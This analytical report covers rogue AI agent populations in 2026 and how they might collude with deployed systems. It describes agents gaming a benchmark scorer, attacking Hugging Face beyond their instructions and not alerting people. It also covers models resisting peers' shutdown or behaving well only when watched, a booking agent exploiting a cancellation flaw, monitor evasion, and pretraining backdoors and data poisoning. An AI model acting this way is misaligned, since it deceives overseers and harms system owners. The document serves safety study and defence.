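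### How frequent incidents could help

Frequent incidents could also make warning easier. They give governments and companies a reason to pay for monitoring, and they give analysts practice. A security team that dealt with rogue agents every week would be more likely to recognise one, and would know their usual behaviour well enough to notice when something was different.

The search for the wiki agents supports this. Outsiders reported nothing for months, but once researchers had published one example, a volunteer using an AI agent found others within hours. His method resembles fingerprinting agents by their language habits and other patterns, a trace that Bollinger and colleagues rate as having only medium value. They also note that their framework was untested because no real-world incidents of the kind it describes had been confirmed, so real cases would show which of the 12 traces work.

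By the base-rate formula, analysts would have to learn enough to cut the detector's false-flag rate from 5% to about 0.1% for its flags to be as reliable with 10,000 incidents as with 200. That might be possible if most rogue agents were copies of a few known types, because software could recognise and set aside thousands of them at once. It would be much harder if the agents kept changing their tools and methods, as the ones that attacked Hugging Face did.

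More money for security does not necessarily improve detection, either. In December, Verma (2026) wrote in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI labs had moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's break-outs, but that the ability to detect a loss of control had not kept pace with AI's capabilities.

Knowing what normal rogue activity looks like helps analysts most against incidental noise, because they can ignore incidents that fit the pattern. But a misaligned system with the same knowledge could imitate those incidents. Analysts could reduce that risk by keeping some detection methods secret and investigating a random sample of incidents that look routine. They could also compare incidents across companies, since a log deletion that looks ordinary at one bank would look much more suspicious if the same assistant had deleted similar logs at five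 others.

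## The agents' message boards of 2026: whether rogue AIs would help misaligned deployed systems

The bank's coding assistant could hide among the traces of rogue agents without ever contacting them. If it did contact them, they might do things for it that it could not safely do on the bank's computers, such as running large programs. No rogue AI population is publicly known to have worked with a misaligned deployed system. The closest evidence comes from agents that OpenAI was testing in mid-2026, which cooperated extensively even though the company had meant to keep them apart.

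### How separate agents became a workforce

OpenAI gave each ExploitGym agent a separate environment and a hacking task. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to attack in the required way. An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 had one of the impossible tasks. On the evening of 8 July, it discovered that it could leave messages in a software store that all the agents used, and posted a request for ideas.

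Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, according to Wijk and colleagues. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many expressed excitement at finding the board, and they immediately began asking each other for help.

The agents soon divided up the work. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger computing budget. PHASEONE10841 sent a file of notes to the new agent, which became the main coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents often passed on parts of the work they received. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had work that came directly or indirectly from this coordinator.

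The agents also invented rules for sharing equipment. An agent could post "HOLD" to ask the others to wait, or "VETO" to block a plan. These rules often worked, but in one case an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, received no answer and went ahead. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with far more time.

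### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some of this progress depended on agents that risked their own tasks. The agents wanted to know how the scorer worked, but it ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and shut down. Some agents therefore arranged for information to reach the board after they shut down. Others ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their tasks. One agent announced a dangerous test that another had urged it to try, and its transcript ends just afterwards. The other agents waited about ten minutes and then warned everyone not to repeat the test.

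The coordinator assigned some agents to recruit others that had little budget left, and these recruiters sometimes pressured them. When one volunteer tried to delay its experiment, another agent urged it to keep its promise because the result would help hundreds of others.

Many of the volunteers thought they had little to lose, so their altruism is less remarkable than it looks. They had already seen an answer obtained by cheating and believed that the scorer would fail them for it. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated, then reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and agreed. A misaligned deployed system would usually risk much more by helping, because it could lose its position if discovered.

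### Why they joined the attack on Hugging Face

The AI systems that classified 100 agents from the busiest hour of the attack found several reasons for most of them:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
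| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely. If the classifications are roughly right, most agents joined because the attack might help with their own tasks, and about a fifth also wanted to help the others. The agents still shared most discoveries freely, and the investigators saw little sign of agents taking from the board without contributing.

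More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part. Many recognised that the attack was outside their instructions. One gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reason for continuing. Another recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting people, and none that did so. An otherwise honest deployed system that came across a rogue group's messages might therefore not tell its owner.

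### One company, one benchmark and one week

Almost all the agents ran on the same unreleased OpenAI model. They all had tasks from the same benchmark, some of them identical, and expected the same scorer to judge them, so a trick that worked for one could work for hundreds. A rogue agent looking for processors and a bank's coding assistant would have much less in common.

OpenAI also chose the dates that the investigators could examine, and nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues point out that the company's agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. The investigation covered neither of these, nor how the behaviour arose in training. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. If so, their helpfulness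 on the board may have been a trained habit applied in the wrong place, and models without that training might not be as helpful to other agents.

collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* analyses about 18,000 posts that agents wrote on the German wiki during a different task, a timed test that required searching the web. The agents first wrote to the wiki on 24 May and began addressing each other directly on 16 June. On 20 June one agent posted a method for getting around a restriction, and 14 minutes later another wrote that it had worked. Activity stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from edits on two days in July.

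This shows that the cooperation did not depend on ExploitGym. But these agents also identified themselves as OpenAI's and shared a task. The researchers could see only the agents' posts, not their private reasoning, so they had less evidence of motives.

### What each side could offer

A rogue AI population and a misaligned deployed system would have different resources:

| | Rogue AI population | Misaligned deployed system |
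|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Hijacked or rented machines that it can use for anything | The owner's machines, with records of their use |
| Money and accounts | Stolen or earned funds, and accounts on many services | Only what its work gives it access to |
| Access | Whatever it can break into | Internal files, credentials and software |
| Capability | Probably older or smaller models | Often a newer and stronger model |
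| Standing | None | The trust of the people who use it |
| Monitoring | No owner to check its work | Checks by its owner and often its developer |

The bank's assistant could give the agents a working password, for instance, and they could use their own computers to analyse whatever it gave them access to. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and includes cases where their interests are merely complementary. So the assistant and the agents would not need to share a final goal to collude.

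Such help could also affect whether a rogue population survives. Crawley and Tanaka count an AI system that is already running as a new member if it begins helping the population to grow. Recruitment therefore adds a member without the need to find another computer. In the cooperative version of their model, the agents make joint attempts to expand, and the population grows when

p(N) > μ / κ

Here p(N) is the chance that a joint attempt by N agents succeeds, μ is still the fraction lost, and κ is still the number added, but now per existing agent. In an invented example where μ is 0.2 and κ is 2, the threshold for growth is 10%. If joint attempts succeed 8% of the time, the population shrinks, but it would start to grow if passwords from a few deployed systems raised the rate to 12%. A recruited system would still be easy to remove if its owner discovered what it was doing.

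### Finding a partner

A rogue AI and a misaligned deployed system would have to find each other before they could exchange anything. This was much easier for the July agents, because they ran at the same time, used the same software store and mostly ran on the same model, so they tended to have the same ideas. Two groups started message boards in that store within about five hours, and PHASEONE10841 did not know about the earlier board. Two agents later invented personal mailboxes, apparently independently. A deployed system and a rogue agent built on different models would be less likely to think of the same meeting place.

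In *Who Else Is In?*, Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents with a secret aim could identify each other in a public discussion. They put three, five or seven agents in a simulated office chat about a payments project. Two had the secret role and knew only that others might share it. The rest were ordinary colleagues told to report anything suspicious. A trial succeeded if the two secret agents named each other within 15 rounds.

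If each agent guesses at random among the other N − 1, the chance that both are right is 1/(N − 1)². The researchers ran 30 trials for each combination, with and without advice on how to signal to a partner:

| Model | No advice: 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents | With advice: 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 43% | 37% | 93% | 57% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 83% | 60% |
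| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 43% | 13% | 3% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 6% | 3% | 25% | 6% | 3% |

Without advice, only Gemini did better than chance. Claude often held back because of the risk of detection, while GPT-5.1 mostly waited for the other agent to reveal itself. With advice, Claude did about as well as Gemini or better, so its earlier failures did not come from a lack of ability. The ordinary colleagues never reported anyone.

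These groups were small, and the agents knew their job was to find a partner. Among 100 agents, the chance that both partners would guess correctly would be about one in 9,800. But a rogue population would not have to hide its existence. It could leave messages in public, where a deployed system with web access might find them even after the agents that wrote them had stopped. Something similar happened on the July board, which a later set of agents rediscovered after 13 July. They adopted a method of signing messages that the earlier agents had developed.

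Agents also meet openly on some sites. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) reports that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks. But people can also read public messages and write their own.

### False identities and traps

A message from a supposed rogue agent could come from a police officer, a criminal or the deployed system's own developer. The July agents had a mild version of this problem on 13 July, when one of them accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action. Several agents then began signing their messages with cryptographic keys. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages in all.

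A signature can show that two messages came from the same sender, but not who the sender is or whether it is telling the truth. A police officer can sign messages as reliably as a rogue agent can. One of the July agents also acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

A simple calculation shows how traps could discourage contact. Let h be the chance that an offer of help is a trap, G the deployed system's gain if the offer is real, and L its loss if the offer is a trap. Replying is worthwhile only if (1 − h)G is greater than hL, which means

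h < G / (G + L)

If the system would lose 19 times as much from exposure as it could gain from a real offer, it should reply only when the chance of a trap, h, is below 5%. A company could raise h to about 9% by sending its own AI systems one fake offer for every ten real ones. The 19-to-1 ratio is again invented, but a system in a valuable position would have a lot to lose (a large L), so it should be easy to deter.

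That assumes the system weighs the risk. Claude's caution in the partner-finding experiment suggests that some models would. The July agents mostly did not, and many joined the board as soon as they found it. Fake offers could discourage cautious systems and expose careless ones. A company would have to interpret the replies carefully, though, since a harmless assistant might answer a strange message because it usually answers messages.

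### Do models protect one another?

A deployed system might help rogue agents because they are AI systems too. Potter and colleagues (2026) found that models sometimes resist the shutdown of other agents they work with, and *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* reports a replication. In some tests, a model grades another agent's poor work, knowing that a failing grade will lead to that agent's shutdown. In others, it manages files on a server that holds the other agent's weights and is about to be shut down. The tests measured how often the model inflated the grade, disabled the shutdown, moved the weights against instructions, or followed the rules only when it thought someone was watching.

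The model also had a record of its past work with the other agent, with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. The replication used 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and score. All five models in the main comparison (Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5) favoured the other agent to some extent, generally more when the record was good. The replication reproduced this pattern more closely than the rates. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original results, while some of Gemini's differed by more than 20.

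The researchers then replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models they tested did not differ significantly in how much they protected the human and the AI. This is good evidence against AI systems having a special loyalty to each other. It suggests that a deployed system might protect a rogue agent that had been a good colleague, but would be just as inclined to protect a person with the same record. A rogue agent the system had never worked with would have no such record.

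Training may change how the tendency appears without removing it. In OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, the rates of the four kinds of misconduct added up to 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 percentage points at three successive stages of training. Unauthorised copying of weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8% over these stages, but behaving well only when monitored rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. Larger models may respond differently.

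### Help without an alliance

A deployed system with no prior harmful aim could also help rogue agents. The July agents began with ordinary test instructions, then received requests and assignments from other agents. They may have treated these messages as further instructions. Clark (2026) worries in *Import AI 472* that such channels could make it easier for AI systems to develop misaligned goals of their own.

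In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues gave live agents email accounts, memory and control of their own computers. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them fail. Some agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, and some unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. The study was designed to find examples, so it did not measure how often either happened. The conditions were also unusually permissive because the researchers had not followed the software's security recommendations.

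If an assistant obeys strangers, a rogue agent may be able to use it without offering anything in return. This could harm the bank as much as an alliance between them would, but it would be simpler to fix. Accepting orders only from verified people would protect the assistant from this kind of manipulation. That rule would be less effective for an assistant that was trying to help the agents, because it would look for other ways to do so.

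Agents can also restrain one another. During the July attack, an agent gained access to an email account and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset. It asked for permission on the message board, another agent objected that this would manipulate a real person, and the first agent dropped the plan. This was an exception, and the group continued the attack.

Deployed systems could also help rogue agents accidentally when people use them to investigate those agents. Wijk and colleagues noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it was analysing. *How good are slop-vestigators?* tested several models on the wiki data, and the best found up to 51% of what the researchers were looking for. OpenAI's models were less likely than others to suggest that the agents came from a company's internal deployment. This was still true after the researchers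 altered the data to point to Anthropic, so the models were probably not just protecting their own developer. A bank that relied on such a model might miss a link between outside rogue agents and one of its own systems.

### Cooperation between different developers' models

None of these experiments and incidents shows that AI systems from different developers would cooperate. The July agents all appear to have used OpenAI's models. Kaushik and colleagues paired each model only with copies of itself. The peer-preservation tests covered models from several developers, but they measured what one model did for another agent, not what two systems did together. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, four agents on one server used Kimi K2.5 and two on another used Claude Opus 4.6, so practices that spread within a server spread between copies of the same model.

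The unexplained websites might eventually provide an example. Axios reports that volunteers have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites and have not connected most of them to any company. Some of the posts could come from other developers' agents, but much of the evidence is unconfirmed.

Independent systems may also be poor at working together. Anthropic finds that agents cooperate efficiently when one can use another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear result. They have more trouble treating each other as "distinct, long-lived peers" with their own goals and no fixed hierarchy. A rogue population and a deployed system would be roughly this kind of peer to each other. The easiest alliance would therefore be between copies of one model, some inside a company and others outside. In the story *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, for example, escaped copies of an AI called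 U3 work closely with the U3 still running at its developer.

### When the stronger system is a rival

In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, some rogue AIs try to free their "imprisoned cousins" from AI companies, but most have no reason to spend their resources on that. The scenario is a variant of *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that builds a series of increasingly powerful AI agents. In the variant, a capable open-weight model starts a wave of rogue AIs in mid-2026, and about 100,000 are running by November. About 70% exist to make money, 20% carry out cyberwarfare, 7% have miscellaneous goals and 3% are destructive.

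In early 2027 the US government uses OpenBrain's much stronger Agent-2 for autonomous cyber operations. Its weights leak, and people begin selling access to them. Within a month Agent-2 is available to anyone with enough computing power. It soon outcompetes and replaces most of the existing rogue population, so the older agents don't gain a powerful ally.

The scenario is fiction and its numbers are guesses. It has 100,000 rogue agents at large by a date when no real rogue population had been confirmed. But the competition it describes is plausible because computing power is limited. A stronger system that needed processors might take them from weaker agents, which would have little to offer it once it had its own accounts and money.

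A misaligned system that stayed inside a company would have other reasons to turn against a rogue population. Rogue agents make people suspicious of AI and more likely to inspect the systems they use. By helping to hunt the rogues, the misaligned system could remove a source of alarm, show that it was useful and gain wider access. In the scenario, the leading companies' AI systems help to suppress the rogues, and the US Department of Defense hires OpenBrain partly to fight the destructive ones. For the later chapters, its author considered having OpenBrain send modified copies of Agent-4, which has also escaped, to hunt the rogues. If those copies shared Agent-4's aims, OpenBrain would be giving them more power while trying to contain Agent-4.

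## The 250-document experiment: rogue AI output in the training data of later models

Rogue agents could also affect AI systems they never contact, including some that do not exist yet. Developers train language models on large amounts of text, much of it from public websites. If rogue agents post text on those sites, later models may learn from it, even after defenders have removed the agents.

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across the whole collection. Then, during post-training, the developer uses smaller, more carefully chosen data to turn the model into a safe assistant or agent. Data poisoning means placing material in the training data that changes how the finished model behaves. An experiment published in October 2025 contradicted earlier studies' assumption that a poisoner would need to control a fixed percentage of the data,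 which for a large model would be a huge amount of text.

### What 250 documents could do

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text. The team added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data to teach a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. This backdoor was harmless. It made the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

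A hundred documents were not enough to poison any of the models, but 250 were enough at every size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not make the poisoned documents less effective.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two other tests. In one, the team taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned models to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present, and the result barely changed when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

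The study did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic post-training. More pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language switch, so some backdoors might fade by themselves. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found complex behaviours, such as bypassing a model's safeguards, harder to implant than gibberish. It is also unclear whether the pattern holds for the largest commercial models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make such a model steal data.

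### From gibberish to harmful actions

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harmful behaviour and a full course of post-training. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor made an agent run a command that would download and execute an attacker's program. The table gives the share of test prompts on which a finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts, for two kinds of trigger:

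| Model size | More effective trigger | Less effective trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The backdoor therefore survived post-training and worked better in larger models. It was also hard to notice, because the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never issued the command without the trigger.

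But 0.1% of the text was about half a million documents. When the researchers used only 2,500, with the less effective trigger, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. That is ten times as many documents as the 2025 study used, for a much weaker effect, which suggests that it takes more poisoned documents to make a model act harmfully than to make it produce gibberish. However, this result comes from a single training run. All three models were also trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether the number of documents needed stays constant as the training data grows.

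### Would rogue agents plant material on purpose?

A rogue agent that knew the trigger for a backdoor in a bank's coding assistant could set it off without having to find a willing partner or persuade one to help. To plan this, though, the agent would have to care about a model that a developer might not train for months. The agents of July 2026 were trying to satisfy a scorer within days and had no reason to make such plans, but a person who released agents deliberately could give them a reason.

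The agents would also have to get their text into a training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment left on a random web page would end up there. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived when software extracted the page's text, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the quality filters of Dolma 3, an open training set. The chance is the product of the three:

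0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, someone would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data. Automated software could do that, but it would leave a lot of evidence. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites and tested only one set of filters, so the rate could be quite different for a commercial developer.

### Traits in unrelated-looking data

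Agents might also pass on a trait without mentioning it. In the original 2025 demonstration of this effect, called subliminal learning, researchers told one model to love cats and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model, trained only on the numbers, sometimes showed a preference for cats too.

This version of the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it appeared with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the model, but disappeared when they updated all of the model's weights. It also depended on using the same introductory text in training and testing. In one case, training raised the share of answers that named wolves from 8.9% to about 50% when the test included that text, but only to about 13% when it didn't. Developers update all the weights in pretraining, so stray numbers on websites are unlikely to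 affect later models in this way.

Ordinary language seems to carry traits better. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues told a model to favour a person, country or religion while it wrote short answers to everyday questions. They deleted every answer that seemed to hint at the preference and trained other models on the rest. When the preference was for Ronald Reagan, the success rate was 96% in Qwen3-14B, 74% in Llama-3.1-8B and 6% in Gemma-4-12B, compared with zero after training on clean data. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that traits could pass through faithful paraphrases, even of text that expressed the opposite view. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a model can also pick up traits related to the original one.

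However, the success of Phantom Transfer depended on the share of the data that was poisoned. In one test, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. In the main experiments, every example was poisoned. Rogue agents could hardly write such a large share of the web, so this danger is greatest if a developer knowingly trains a model on text from AI agents without realising that some of them were rogue.

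### Filling the web with poor text

Rogue agents could also make later models worse just by adding a lot of text to the web, where AI text is already common. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that almost a quarter of the pages open to automated collection contained some AI text in August 2026, and that this share had been growing by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025.

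The usual worry is model collapse, in which models trained on AI output gradually lose the rarer parts of human writing and become more uniform. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes research showing that developers can limit this by adding AI text to the original human text instead of replacing it.

AI text can even be useful. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion weights. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third AI-rewritten web pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same quality 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Models trained only on AI-written "textbooks" did notably worse than those trained on ordinary web text, and models trained on a mixture with two-thirds textbooks also did worse. The experiments covered only one round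 of training, so they could not show damage that builds up over several generations of models.

Kang and colleagues' text was meant to be useful, whereas a rogue population might leave spam, logs and half-finished messages. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) tested text closer to this by training a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on about 232,000 posts from Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. The model's score on a truthfulness test fell from 23.1% with the lightest training to 18.7% with the heaviest. Its alignment rating fell from 90.6 to 80.0, then rose to 92.5.

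Larger models may be more sensitive to bad text. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that corrupting the same share of the training data reduced general quality more in larger models. But a rogue population would have to write an enormous amount of text to change the corrupted share much, and developers routinely check for a general loss of quality.

### Learning from stories about AI

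A model also learns from its training data what people expect an AI to do. If the web fills up with accounts of AI agents that steal passwords and deceive their owners, later models may be more likely to act that way.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by pretraining four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights. One read ordinary web text, and another read the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two read ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. The researchers then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of situations. Some of these situations matched the invented documents and others did not:

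| Training text | Bad choices, matching situations | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The bad stories raised the rate by 6 points in the situations they described and had no effect elsewhere. The good stories had a much larger effect. After post-training, the model trained on the bad stories made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because post-training can more easily correct behaviour that a model has already learned well. But some models trained on the bad stories late in pretraining remained worse after post-training.

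These were multiple-choice questions for fairly small models, so they don't show what a capable agent would do. Commercial models provide some indirect evidence. In May 2026, The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic blamed Claude's blackmail attempts in tests on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Anthropic is well placed to investigate the cause, but it was stating a belief, not reporting a controlled comparison like the one by Tice and colleagues.

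A rogue population would add real cases to the web's many stories about dangerous AI. People would probably write most of the new text, since one serious incident can produce thousands of articles and comments. But the experiment suggests that, with so many stories already there, more of them would make only a modest difference.

### When several developers' models share a flaw

Companies and governments often use one AI system to check another. A bank might have one developer's model write its software and a second developer's model look for sabotage. This works best if the two models fail at different times, but they might fail together if both developers trained on the same poisoned pages.

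Let p be the chance that each model has a particular flaw, and ρ the correlation between them, which is 0 if the flaws are independent and 1 if the models always have or lack the flaw together. The chance that both have it is

P(both) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

As an invented example, if p is 5% and the flaws are independent, the chance that both models are flawed is 0.25%, or one in 400. If ρ is 0.5, that chance rises to about 2.6%, or one in 38. The bank's risk is then about ten times higher, although neither model is more likely to be flawed than before. If the flaw is a backdoor, the same trigger could also make both models fail at the same moment.

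This would make a covert takeover easier. Misaligned deployed systems from different developers would normally have to find each other and agree on a plan. If they shared the same hidden behaviour, they could act together without contact, and a monitor that also had it might ignore them.

Developers draw on shared sources. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplied 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 and all of those in two other widely used open collections, DCLM and FineWeb, according to Graf and colleagues. Commercial developers may collect and filter their own data, but much of it comes from the same public web.

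None of these experiments measured how strongly failures are correlated across different developers' models. Anthropic said that several companies' models had shown behaviour like Claude's blackmail, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives*. A shared source could explain this, but so could the companies' similar training methods. In Phantom Transfer, the success rate of the same kind of data ranged from 6% to 96% across models, which is a reason to expect only a partial correlation.

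A shared flaw also has one advantage for defenders. When one developer finds it, the others know what to test for.

### What the agents of 2026 left behind

The agents that used public websites in 2026 left a lot of text. collusion.wiki offers the roughly 18,000 posts from the German wiki for download, and Willison republished them as a searchable database (*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, 2026). *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 30,000 more possible traces on a web security service, some from as early as November 2025.

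No developer has publicly confirmed whether this text entered its training data. The posts were on public pages for months, so web crawlers could have copied them. A human moderator deleted some of them, and filters may have removed others.

The fact that 250 documents were enough in the experiment doesn't show that 18,000 posts are dangerous. Those documents all taught the same response to the same trigger, while the posts mostly contained test answers and messages about a task. The posts also amount to far less text than the invented stories of Tice and colleagues. Willison's database is 68 megabytes, or perhaps 17 million tokens, while the stories of bad behaviour came to about 5.5 billion tokens.

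### How well the defences work

Filtering works best when the unwanted text has an obvious subject. Tice and colleagues used a list of forbidden terms to remove about 9% of the pretraining text, and bad choices fell from 45% to 31%. Ordinary quality filters also help by accident. Graf and colleagues found that these filters removed about 94% of the pages with planted comments, but almost as many pages with natural ones. Having an AI system rewrite the remaining text, as some developers do to improve their data, destroyed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims.

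Filters do much worse against hidden traits. Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences that work on the data, and none reliably removed the trait. In one, they told a model exactly how the attack worked and asked it to remove suspicious examples. In another, a different model paraphrased every answer.

Another approach is to record where each document came from and trust some sources less. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing old and new copies of a page to find recent additions. Both measures could have caught the agents' wiki posts, but the researchers did not test them. Watermarks, hidden patterns that identify AI-written text, would be less useful because someone running an open-weight model can leave them out. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) shows mathematically that cleaning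 and watermarking can prevent model collapse under some conditions and fail under others.

Developers can also license text from publishers, or keep archives from before AI agents were common. An archive from 2015 can't contain a rogue agent's writing, but it also lacks any information about recent events. Newer licensed text may include AI writing that the publisher didn't notice. None of these studies measured how much protection licensed data gives.

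The evidence is mixed on whether later training removes the effects of poisoned data. Graf and colleagues poisoned their models to prefer one company to its rival. Clean post-training cut the effect in their largest model from 19.0 percentage points to 2.6, and it generally removed more of the effect in larger models. But Hu and colleagues' hidden command survived almost unchanged and was strongest in their largest model. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean training on people's preferences switched off a backdoor that made models obey harmful requests. The results probably differ because post-training corrects the behaviours it covers. Developers routinely train models to refuse harmful requests, but they can't train against a command they don't know about.

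Adding good examples seems to work better than removing bad ones. In the study by Tice and colleagues, the model trained on stories of good behaviour made bad choices 9% of the time after post-training, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The researchers had told both models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Training on the stories also lowered average ability by up to 4 points. Anthropic had similar results with fictional stories about admirable AIs and documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow. Another kind of training improved Claude's scores on the targeted behaviour but not on separate audits, which could make a problem harder to detect without solving it.

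Developers can also audit a finished model. In Phantom Transfer, such audits sometimes revealed the hidden preference, but they did worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger. If developers find a flaw from pretraining, they may have to retrain the model from scratch.

Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because attackers must choose their material before defenders examine the data and the model. That advantage is smaller if nobody is looking for the particular behaviour. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's actions before it carries them out, for example by allowing only approved commands or asking a person to confirm risky ones. A fixed list of approved commands also helps when models share a flaw, because it does not rely on a second model's judgement.

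## Public and business reactions to the 2026 incidents: loss of trust in legitimate AI agents

Restricting an agent to approved commands protects its owner from hidden flaws but makes the agent less useful. Companies will accept this limitation more readily if they distrust AI agents in general. A rogue AI population could spread distrust to agents that work as intended, because a business often cannot tell whether an unfamiliar agent is rogue.

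### The gym booking in Australia

On 10 August 2026, Australia's ABC reported that a personal assistant agent had broken into a gym's booking system. The agent's owner, identified only as Andrew, had asked it to book his morning classes. According to Information Age, he was using OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to a person's email, calendar and other accounts. The agent found a way to book classes months ahead, which the gym did not allow.

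Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked the agent whether it could move him up. The agent discovered that the booking software did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by removing the person at the top of the list, then reported that Andrew was now third. When he asked it to reverse the change, it replied, "Bad news – I can't add them back". He later had the agent write to the software company about the flaw.

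Many readers doubted the story because it depends on Andrew's own account and he works for a company that sells AI products. The government still responded within a day. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), which advises the public on computer security, told people to use agents only for low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access, and have a person approve the agents' actions.

The agent was hardly part of a rogue population, since Andrew could switch it off and had asked it to move him up the list. But its requests to the gym would have looked much the same coming from a thief or a rogue agent. Schneier (2026) concluded in *AI Genie in the Wild* that AI will find and exploit any weakness, so defences have to improve quickly. One of his readers wanted the gym to expel Andrew and everyone else to shun people who use AI. Another described a friend with no programming experience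 who was building a website to rent out a holiday home. An owner like that could probably block agents more easily than find every flaw in the site.

### Opinion before and after July

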